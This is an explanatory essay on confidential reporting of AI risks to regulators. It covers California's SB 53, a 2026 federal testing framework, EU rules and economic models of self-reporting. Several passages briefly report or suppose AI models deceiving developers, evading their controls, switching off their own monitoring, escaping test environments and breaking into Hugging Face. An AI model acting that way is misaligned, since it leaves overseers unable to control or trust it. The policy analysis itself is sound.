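# Confidential reporting of AI risks to regulators and its effect on deployment decisions

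## What developers must report, to whom, and what stays confidential

Confidential reporting of AI risks means telling a public authority, but not the public, about dangers in an AI model. The companies that train the most capable models test them before and after release, and occasionally a test or an accident produces a dangerous finding, for example that a model can break into computer networks without help or has found a way around the software that monitors it. The developer must then decide whether to tell a government, though the law settles this in some cases. It must also decide whether to release, restrict or delay the model, or keep using it.

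People disagree about how much confidential reporting affects deployment decisions. Some expect developers to report more, and more frankly, if nobody outside government will read the report. Others think a report that customers, rivals and journalists never see puts little pressure on anyone. A third view is that the effect depends mostly on what the authority can do with the report and whether the public can read it later. These claims are all about particular reporting channels with their own rules, so this section starts with those rules.

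Confidential regulatory disclosure (or confidential disclosure) means giving a public authority information about a model's risks that the authority is not allowed to publish, or normally does not. Public disclosure means publishing the same kind of information. A company deploys a model externally when it makes the model available to people outside the company, and internally when it uses the model itself, for instance to write its own code. Internal deployment can start long before release. Outsiders can try out a released model, but what they know about an internal one depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses or is required to tell them.

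### What California developers must publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, specifies which disclosures are public and which are confidential. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", those who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

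Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

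A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The framework must also describe how the company reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The company must follow the framework or face a civil penalty. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

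Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, either before or when they deploy it. A smaller frontier developer's report needs to include only a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement.

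Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

All of this depends on the word "deploy", which the statute defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A limited release to a few customers seems to count. Giving outside testers access does not, because the definition excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Internal use does not count either, so a developer can run a model inside the company indefinitely without having to publish a transparency report on it.

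### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives reports under the law. They must do this every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell the Office in writing. The developer writes the summary and keeps the full assessment, and SB 53 does not expressly give the Office power to demand it.

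Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents. Roughly, these are events in which a model or its stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have hurt people or caused catastrophic damage, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must quickly alert the police or another suitable authority.

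An incident report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The Office could presumably ask for more on its form. But the Legislature did not require developers to report what they have since done about the model or whether they are still running it, which is the information most relevant to deployment decisions.

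The Office runs a single online portal for both kinds of document. Developers and members of the public can submit reports there confidentially, according to Cal OES's web page introducing the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

### Who may read the confidential reports

The Office must review every incident report that a developer files. The Office or the state Attorney General may then pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The same rules apply to reports from whistleblowers, who under SB 53 are employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

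The Office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are not on the list of documents that officials may pass on, and the duty to review covers only incident reports. The Office could perhaps show the Governor an alarming summary, since the statute doesn't explicitly forbid it. But the California Legislature expressly permitted officials to share the other documents and not the summaries, so a cautious official might well conclude that sharing one is prohibited.

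The California Public Records Act lets people demand government documents, but it exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports.

The public may instead get an annual summary. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute requires the Office to send this report to the Legislature and the Governor but does not specify whether it must be published, though legislative staff described it at the time as a public summary. The report will not name companies, and it covers only incidents, so it will not include information from the internal-use summaries, even in anonymous form.

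Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January and starts using it on the company's own software. In February, the company assesses the internal risks and finds that the model could mount a serious cyberattack if it escaped its controls. The company sends a summary to the Office with the next quarterly batch, and a few officials read it. In March, the safety team finds that the same model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, if outsiders could use it. That risk comes from release and does not obviously result from internal use, so on a plain reading the company does not yet have to tell anyone outside about it. If the company releases the model in June, it must publish a summary of the March assessment by the day of release, but if it shelves the model, it might never disclose the finding.

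So the confidential summaries are mainly relevant to whether a company should keep using a model internally. SB 53 relies on public disclosure to influence release decisions, and a company can wait until it releases the model to make that disclosure.

### How internal-use assessments became confidential

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, announced amendments that would add a requirement for the largest AI companies to make disclosures to the public. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described them as a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement, based on the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

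Two months later the bill was much narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators had dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, and had limited some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. The last change removed risk assessments for models that developers use internally from the public disclosure requirements. Developers would instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The rewritten text was less than a week old, and staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

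At that point, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three more business groups opposed it unless it was amended further. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that the law had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. That judgement concerns the law as a whole and is weak grounds for attributing the internal-use change to any one company.

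The Legislature gave a different official reason in the last section of the act, where it found that releasing incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits access to government records.

The argument for confidentiality is plausible for incident reports, since a report filed days after a break-in might describe a vulnerability that nobody has yet fixed. It is weaker for the quarterly internal-use summaries, because the company writes them itself and can leave out dangerous details. The same act lets developers remove sensitive passages from published documents and explain the removal, and legislators did not explain in their finding why this approach would not also work for the summaries.

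The committee's own reasoning also includes a comparison that seems to favour publication over confidentiality. Staff argued that summaries from internal use were particularly important "because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and they approved of the working group's comparison with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it.

The usual argument for confidential reporting in other industries is that secrecy makes companies more forthcoming. This may well be true of AI developers too, but California legislators did not give it as the reason for this exemption in their finding.

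### The federal channel

SB 53 lets developers keep findings made before release to themselves until release day, but a newer federal arrangement covers those findings. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The group was led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

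Under the framework, the agencies use a classified benchmarking process to measure how good models are at advanced cyber operations and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model is above that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials on choosing those partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to the government's access. The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish any.

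What changes hands is also different from what California collects. A Californian official reads the company's summary of the company's own assessment. Under the federal framework the government gets the model and can make its own finding, which ought to be harder for a developer to shade. On the other hand the order covers cyber capabilities only. A model that could help with a biological weapon, or one that deceives its developer, does not meet the definition on that account. The order imposes no duty to report incidents either. (A separate section sets up a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry on a voluntary basis, to check software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. That concerns flaws in software, and need not involve any report on the model that found them.)

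The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models, so the agencies cannot turn the framework into a licence. An earlier draft set a window of 90 days, which was later cut to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the cut because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". If he is right about the purpose of the shorter window, its designers wanted review to fit around the launch date. He also said, in remarks that appear in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), that the framework should apply only to models that are a real step up in cyber capability.

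Later in June, while the framework was still unwritten, OpenAI presented its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities to the government before launch, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August, but the White House did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and again in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops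 developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the order, but the public cannot check any other part of the arrangement.

In California the reports are confidential, but anyone can look up what a developer has to send. Under the federal framework, both the reports and the agreed terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it is cooperating has done everything the framework calls for.

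### Europe, New York and Illinois

Developers with models on the European market deal with another authority, the European AI Office. The EU's AI Act is binding, and a Code of Practice sets out steps developers can take to comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarises both but states that it does not replace the legal texts. Signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The term covers serious disruption to critical infrastructure, major cybersecurity breaches (including theft of model weights), deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

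European reports must be more detailed than Californian ones. A developer must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. European officials should therefore learn how the company responded, which Californian reports may not include. The AI Office can also request more information. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information and model access, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

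New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as close to SB 53, with faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) counts both the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. According to Ziosi, they share its approach of trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

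The table puts the main channels side by side. Its European and New York rows follow Kodama and Chen.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What the developer provides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident reports; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use (large developers only) | Frameworks (large developers only) and transparency reports, with redactions; nothing from the confidential reports except whatever becomes public of the anonymised annual incident report from 2027 |
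| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York State | Incident reports, on a shorter deadline than California's | Frameworks, in more detail than California requires |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | European AI Office | Serious incident reports with root causes and corrective measures | The guide mentions no duty to publish incident reports |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | Access to the model for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The executive order; as of mid-October 2026, neither the framework nor the benchmarks |

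The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls that several large technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, probably doesn't create a channel for reporting to regulators. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers: controls on the models, internal teams that check the controls, third-party auditors, and a committee of the company's own board that reads the audit reports and makes sure problems are fixed. None of the four involves sending a report to a government. The companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If an auditor found a danger, the report would go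 to board members who can stop a launch but also answer to shareholders.

California may expand its incident reporting. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November on several measures, including expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Ziosi writes that California still has to ensure, among other things, that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

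## The case that confidentiality brings more reports

California legislators justified confidential reports on public safety grounds. Most people who favour a private channel argue instead that a company will tell an official things it would never publish.

A developer that publishes a dangerous finding might help rivals copy the model, give lawyers evidence for a lawsuit, show attackers which safeguard fails, or scare off customers. It can reduce these risks by writing a vaguer report, or by deciding that a borderline result doesn't call for one. If only a few officials will read the report, most of these risks shrink, and the developer has less reason to leave out details.

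The industry makes much the same argument. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use the information only for safety and security. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member firms in the first year, but gives no examples.

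### Differential disclosure and safe harbours

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known design for reporting privately to government. Three of its ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind, so the design may partly reflect what a developer thought it could accept.

They expected developers to hesitate to report for four reasons. Competitors might get hold of a developer's commercial secrets, bad news might damage its reputation, reports might expose it to lawsuits, and competitors might avoid all these risks by declining to take part.

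One proposed answer to the worry about secrets is differential disclosure, which would give different recipients different parts of the information. Only the government would learn how a developer builds and deploys its models, including the design, data and computing power behind current and planned training runs. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to the government, other participating developers and selected outside experts. An incident report would therefore describe the hazardous use but not the architecture of the model involved. A list of known flaws in the developer's own software would go only to the government, while the results of attempts to break into its systems would go to all three groups. Developers could also limit who sees what inside government, for instance by showing evidence of a dangerous capability to only one agency.

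Kolt and colleagues would remove the developer's name from some reports before other companies and experts read them, to protect reputations, though officials would normally still see the name. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to guess the developer from the tests it ran, which seems quite likely when so few companies train frontier models. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, to prevent free-riding.

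Confidentiality alone does not protect a company from legal liability, because the company can be sued over a report that the public has never read. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, rules that protect companies from liability arising from their participation. They point to environmental and financial regulation as models but do not draft a rule, so it is unclear which claims a safe harbour would block. They would also punish companies that misreport negligently or deliberately.

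Kolt and colleagues' framework is much more open than California's channel for internal-use summaries, because it would also send risk information to rival developers and independent experts, who might notice something officials had missed.

### What later proposals reserve for regulators

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to models that companies use in-house. It proposes that developers publish a high-level account of what these models can do, what they are for, and how the company controls them, and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Those details include how much computing power goes to internal models, where in the training process those models work and how autonomously, how the monitoring software operates, and which employees have access.

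Supporters of confidentiality also make an argument about competition, separate from the one about candour. If a company announced that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up their own research in response. With confidential reporting, the company could tell the regulator about the shift without alerting its rivals.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that companies put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because an account of how a company vets staff and restricts access could help a malicious employee. The paper considers evidence about whether the model itself misbehaves more suitable for a public summary, which companies could redact to protect intellectual property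 or public safety. It also advises them to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read what they publish. It adds that companies should not withhold important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to receive it merely because the information is confidential.

Both proposals pair a confidential report with a public one, so they support keeping some details secret but not California's decision to keep the entire quarterly internal-use summaries confidential.

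### When it pays to report oneself

These proposals rest on a claim about incentives, and economists worked out the basic theory long before anyone applied it to AI. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled people who have done something harmful and must decide whether to tell the authorities. Someone who reports the act pays a sanction *r* for certain. Someone who keeps quiet faces an examination with probability *p*, and pays a larger sanction *s* if the examiner finds out. Assuming that people care only about the average cost, they report if and only if

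*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

Suppose the fine is 200 and the authority catches one offender in five. Keeping quiet then costs 40 on average, so offenders will come forward if the fine for those who report is 40 or less. At exactly 40, the harmful act costs an offender as much as it did before, so the authority deters as many people. But it saves money because it no longer has to examine the offenders who have confessed. Replacing a gamble with a certain fine of 40 also benefits people who dislike risk.

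The authority can also set *r* too low. A person in the model compares the benefit of the harmful act with the lower of the two sanctions, so a complete pardon for anyone who reports would remove the deterrent. For AI, this suggests a narrow safe harbour that removes the extra legal exposure created by the report but leaves the company liable for harm caused by its AI model.

Kaplow and Shavell's model doesn't address secrecy. Applying it to the choice between public and confidential reporting requires counting lost customers and reputation as part of *r*. Publication then raises *r*, so some companies that would have filed a confidential report will not report at all. The AI case also differs in that a company may discover a danger through careful testing without having done anything wrong.

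### Why bank supervisors keep their ratings secret

The closest argument about secrecy itself comes from banking. Supervisors in the United States examine most banks at least once a year and rate each from 1 (best) to 5. They rely partly on what the bank tells them. By law, the bank may not publish the examination report without the supervisor's permission.

Publishing this information would save investors the expense of gathering it again, but Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that publication would also make it more expensive to collect in the first place. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain the mechanism. A bank that gives its supervisor bad news has to deal with the supervisor's response and, if the supervisor publishes the news, the market's response as well. A healthy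 bank doesn't mind this, but it gives weak banks, which the supervisor most needs to hear about, a reason to hold back. The supervisor then has to accept worse information or spend more to obtain it.

Prescott's argument also explains why the law bars banks from publishing their own ratings. If they were free to publish, the banks with the best ratings would do so at once. Investors would think less of the rest, so the best of those would publish too, and so on until only the weakest stayed silent. Voluntary publication would therefore have almost the same effect as compulsory publication.

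The same process may occur under AI reporting rules. SB 53 restricts what the Office of Emergency Services does with the internal-use summaries, but it does not seem to stop a developer from publishing its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could publish redacted versions of their quarterly reports with little extra work. If the more careful developers did this, outsiders might treat silence as a bad sign, and confidentiality would protect the other developers less than it appears to. The effect would probably be weaker than in banking. Prescott and Slivinski assume that a bank cannot issue a fake report, and an examiner assigns the rating. An AI developer writes its own summary, so a reassuring summary is weaker evidence than a good bank rating.

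The argument applies only where the supervisor needs the company's cooperation to learn the facts. The 2009 stress test measured whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a severe economic shock. Prescott and Slivinski approved of publishing the results because the test was meant to restore investors' confidence. Goldstein and Sapra reviewed the arguments about stress tests in general and also think publication is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, although it may lead individual banks to behave less efficiently.

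The American voluntary framework for testing models before release falls between an examination and a stress test. Officials run their own benchmarks, but a developer can decline to hand over the model, and might well do so if it expected the agencies to publish a bad score.

### A worked example

This example illustrates the candour argument, with losses in arbitrary units. A developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a nearly finished model. Launching without a fix would cost 30 in expected liability, and delaying the launch to fix the flaw would cost 100. If the developer has to report the flaw publicly, launching without a fix costs another 90 in lost sales and reputation. If it hides the flaw, it has a one-in-five chance of being found out and losing 200, which adds an expected loss of 40 to the 30 in liability.

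| What the developer does | Cost if reports are public | Cost if reports are confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw and launches without fixing it | 30 + 90 = 120 | 30 |
| Reports the flaw, delays and fixes it | 100 | 100 |
| Hides the flaw and launches without fixing it | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

Under the public rule, the developer hides the flaw because hiding it costs 70 and the cheapest way to report it costs 100. Under the confidential rule, the developer reports the flaw because it can report and launch for 30. It launches without a fix in both cases, but in the second a regulator knows about the flaw.

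The result depends on the numbers. The developer would report even under the public rule if publicity added less than 40 to the cost of launching, if the chance of discovery rose from 20% to more than 35%, or if the loss on discovery rose from 200 to more than 350. So a government can get developers to report without promising confidentiality if it detects concealment often enough or punishes it heavily enough.

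CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) makes this point against Prescott. Even in his model, the post notes, banks have reasons to deceive their supervisors in private, and supervisors need penalties to prevent it. The post recommends raising the penalties for untruthful or incomplete disclosures and then publishing more of what supervisors learn, though it says there is little research on the costs and benefits of doing so.

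Penalizing concealment is harder in AI, at least for now. A penalty works only if someone might discover the concealment, and outsiders know little about the models that companies use internally. SB 53 also caps its civil penalties. While detection is poor and penalties are limited, the case for a confidential channel is stronger.

### Is it publicity that deters developers?

There is some evidence that AI developers share more in private. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways round the classifiers, and the companies used these findings to improve their safeguards. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems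 and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess them. The companies would be very unlikely to offer the general public the same access.

But METR cannot fine anyone, and the government testers were evaluating models, not enforcing a law. These cases show that developers will confide in a discreet outsider with no power over them, but they are much weaker evidence of how frank a developer would be with a regulator who might punish it.

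The Frontier Model Forum gives some reason to doubt this. Its list of fears includes regulatory penalties, and it warns that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if sharing information with other companies can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can limit damage to a company's reputation but cannot stop a regulator from concluding that the company's practices are inadequate. They argue that developers will benefit from finding problems early and that a written record makes it risky to mislead. But they admit that a regulator without access to the models and the systems around them may be unable to tell whether a report is accurate.

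Publicity also deters developers less than the candour argument suggests, at least sometimes. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results, including a large jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is weak evidence, since a frightening capability can also serve as an advertisement. A better example, which Delaney and colleagues mention in a footnote, is unlikely to have impressed customers. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally penalised or rewarded Mythos Preview's written reasoning during training, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. The company also said it was uncertain how far the mistake had affected the final model's reasoning.

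Companies seem most reluctant to publish information about their defences. Delaney and colleagues say that their recommendations on insider threats, in particular, go beyond current industry practice. A confidential annex could plausibly supply this missing information. The published record suggests that confidential reports of model misbehaviour would add detail, but that outsiders could sometimes learn of the problem in other ways.

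### Lawsuits, and the option of not looking

Liability might keep developers from reporting even if their reports stay confidential. A report to an agency proves that the company knew about a danger on a certain date, and exempting it from public records requests does not by itself reduce the company's liability for harm. In the worked example, a confidential report stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 40 to the developer's expected legal costs. A legislature that offers confidentiality without a safe harbour from liability may therefore get fewer reports than it expects.

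Kaplow and Shavell thought that real enforcement schemes often made this mistake. They observed that people who confess often get only a modest reduction in penalties, even when the authorities would probably not have caught them. They also noted that some people know they are unlikely to be caught, and that others, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin, don't realise they have done anything reportable.

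An AI developer can choose not to look for problems it would have to report. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose safety test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about companies scrutinising their own governance. Confidential reporting reduces this temptation because a bad result does the company less harm, but it doesn't remove the temptation, since the regulator still receives the result. Someone has to require the tests as well as the reports, or the regulator may receive many reassuring reports from companies that did not test rigorously.

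### Can regulators keep the secrets and use them?

Developers will be candid only if they trust the agency not to leak. Kolt and colleagues say a suitable agency needs independence, strong information security, enough technical competence to understand the reports, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They say governments still have to build this combination. An agency that collected every frontier developer's secrets would also be an attractive target, and a single leak could lead all of them to write vaguer reports.

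Candid reports have little value if the agency doesn't understand or act on them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as the capacity to act on them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that if outsiders had known much more about the positions and uninsured deposits of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, they might have raised alarms about risks that regulators were not recognising. That is easy to say in hindsight, but it is a real difficulty for Prescott's argument about how much supervisors learn, because here the supervisors apparently failed to recognise the danger.

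Some officials who have worked in confidential supervision have wanted less secrecy. According to the ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig, as vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, suggested that regulators consider requiring banks to disclose significant findings, such as examiners' concerns about weak controls. The bank's managers could publish the findings with their own explanations.

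Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge in a footnote that publication may force a supervisor to act early. They reply that supervisors have their own incentives and may not disclose accurately, so someone should audit the supervisor after a bank fails. The same kind of audit would suit AI. If a model caused serious harm after its developer had filed a confidential warning, an independent investigator could establish when officials read the warning and how they responded.

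## The case that secrecy weakens the pressure to act

In the worked example, confidentiality led the developer to report the flaw to the regulator, but the developer still launched the model without fixing it. Critics of confidential reporting expect this to happen often. A developer that finds a danger has to choose between an expensive delay and a profitable launch, and the critics think outside reactions can persuade it to delay. Customers may cancel, investors may sell, insurers may raise their premiums, rivals may advertise a safer product, researchers may dispute the results, and voters may complain to politicians, but none of them can react to a report they don't know about.

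California's legislators accepted much of this in SB 53. The act's findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Yet the act keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential, and CalMatters (2025) observed that its transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues more cautiously that reliable information for users, civil society and policymakers is "far from sufficient" for good governance, but close to necessary.

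Most critics in 2026 attacked the unpublished federal testing framework and said less about California's filings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The critics' arguments apply only partly to company reports, because under the federal framework officials can examine the model themselves.

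### Customers, investors and rivals

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two models, and one developer has told a state agency that its model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. If the group knew, it might buy the other model or insist on a fix first, and its insurer might charge more to cover it. If the report is confidential, the developer keeps the sale and can leave the flaw alone. The rival that spent money on better monitoring loses out, because the group can't see the advantage of its model.

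When Anthropic supported SB 53, it argued that without transparency requirements, companies may face incentives to put growth ahead of safety, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall count insurers, auditors and users among those who need credible evidence about risk. They warn that developers may have reasons to conceal or distort this evidence, and they propose limiting confidentiality protections as one remedy.

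This pressure is probably weakest for the worst risks. The hospitals care whether a model leaks patient records, but they lose nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon. Customers might even prefer a more dangerous model if it is also more capable. For catastrophic risks, the argument relies more on pressure from insurers, investors worried about a disaster, and voters.

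### The worked example with a larger penalty for hiding

With the original numbers, publicity doesn't lead the developer to fix the flaw either, because it expects to lose less by hiding the flaw than by delaying. Publicity starts to help when the expected loss from hiding the flaw rises. Suppose a developer caught hiding a flaw loses 400 instead of 200, and the chance of discovery is still one in five.

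| What the developer does | Cost if reports are public | Cost if reports are confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw and launches without fixing it | 30 + 90 = 120 | 30 |
| Reports the flaw, delays and fixes it | 100 | 100 |
| Hides the flaw and launches without fixing it | 30 + 80 = 110 | 30 + 80 = 110 |

The developer now reports under either rule. If reports are public, it delays the launch and fixes the flaw, because it loses 100 that way and would lose 120 by launching without a fix. If reports are confidential, it launches without a fix and loses 30. The switch happens once the loss on discovery passes 350.

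Let *x* be what publicity adds to the cost of launching with a reported flaw, and *h* the expected loss from hiding it. Under the public rule, delay is the cheapest choice only if

30 + *x* > 100 and 30 + *h* > 100,

so *x* and *h* must both be more than 70. If publicity adds only 50, the developer publishes the flaw and launches anyway, at a cost of 80. If *h* is below both 70 and *x*, it hides the flaw. Under the confidential rule *x* disappears from the calculation, and the developer fixes the flaw only if a fix costs less than the 30 it expects to pay in liability. Raising the penalty for concealment can get a regulator more reports, but in this example it does nothing by itself to delay a launch.

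The result therefore depends on the size of *x*, and the 90 in the table is invented. If customers would not care much about a published flaw, publicity would probably achieve little.

### Disputing the developer's interpretation

If a model breaks out of its test environment in three attempts out of a hundred, the developer might conclude that the model is dangerous, that the environment was badly built, or that the test was unrealistic. The developer has a financial interest in the last two explanations. Outside researchers could challenge its interpretation if the result were published, but under confidential reporting only officials can do so.

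The argument that followed OpenAI's public account of how its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face is an example of this check. Common Dreams quoted Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to the word "rogue" and said the cause was faulty reward functions in a task that people had given the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed instead that "the AI itself was the attacker". Readers could compare these interpretations with OpenAI's, but an official who had only a private report might have seen only the company's.

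In Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, applied the same reasoning to the federal framework. He thinks an evaluation is meant to have someone other than the developer tell the public whether the developer's safety claims are sound. That would also let businesses that use the model determine whether a later failure came from the model or from how they had set it up. He argues that independent scholars can't verify the process if the public knows neither the evaluators nor their criteria.

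Government experts can provide some of this check in private. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. But Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That makes it less independent than an outside auditor would be. The objection is more serious for California's quarterly summaries, because developers write them.

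### When nobody can see what the regulator does

Officials who receive an alarming report may do nothing because they are busy, don't understand it, or have political superiors who want the model released. If the report is secret, nobody outside can blame them.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, complained that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and leaves no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argued that the crucial difference is between governance, which has published thresholds, fixed timelines and results that people can understand, and discretion, which depends on relationships and, too often, on politics.

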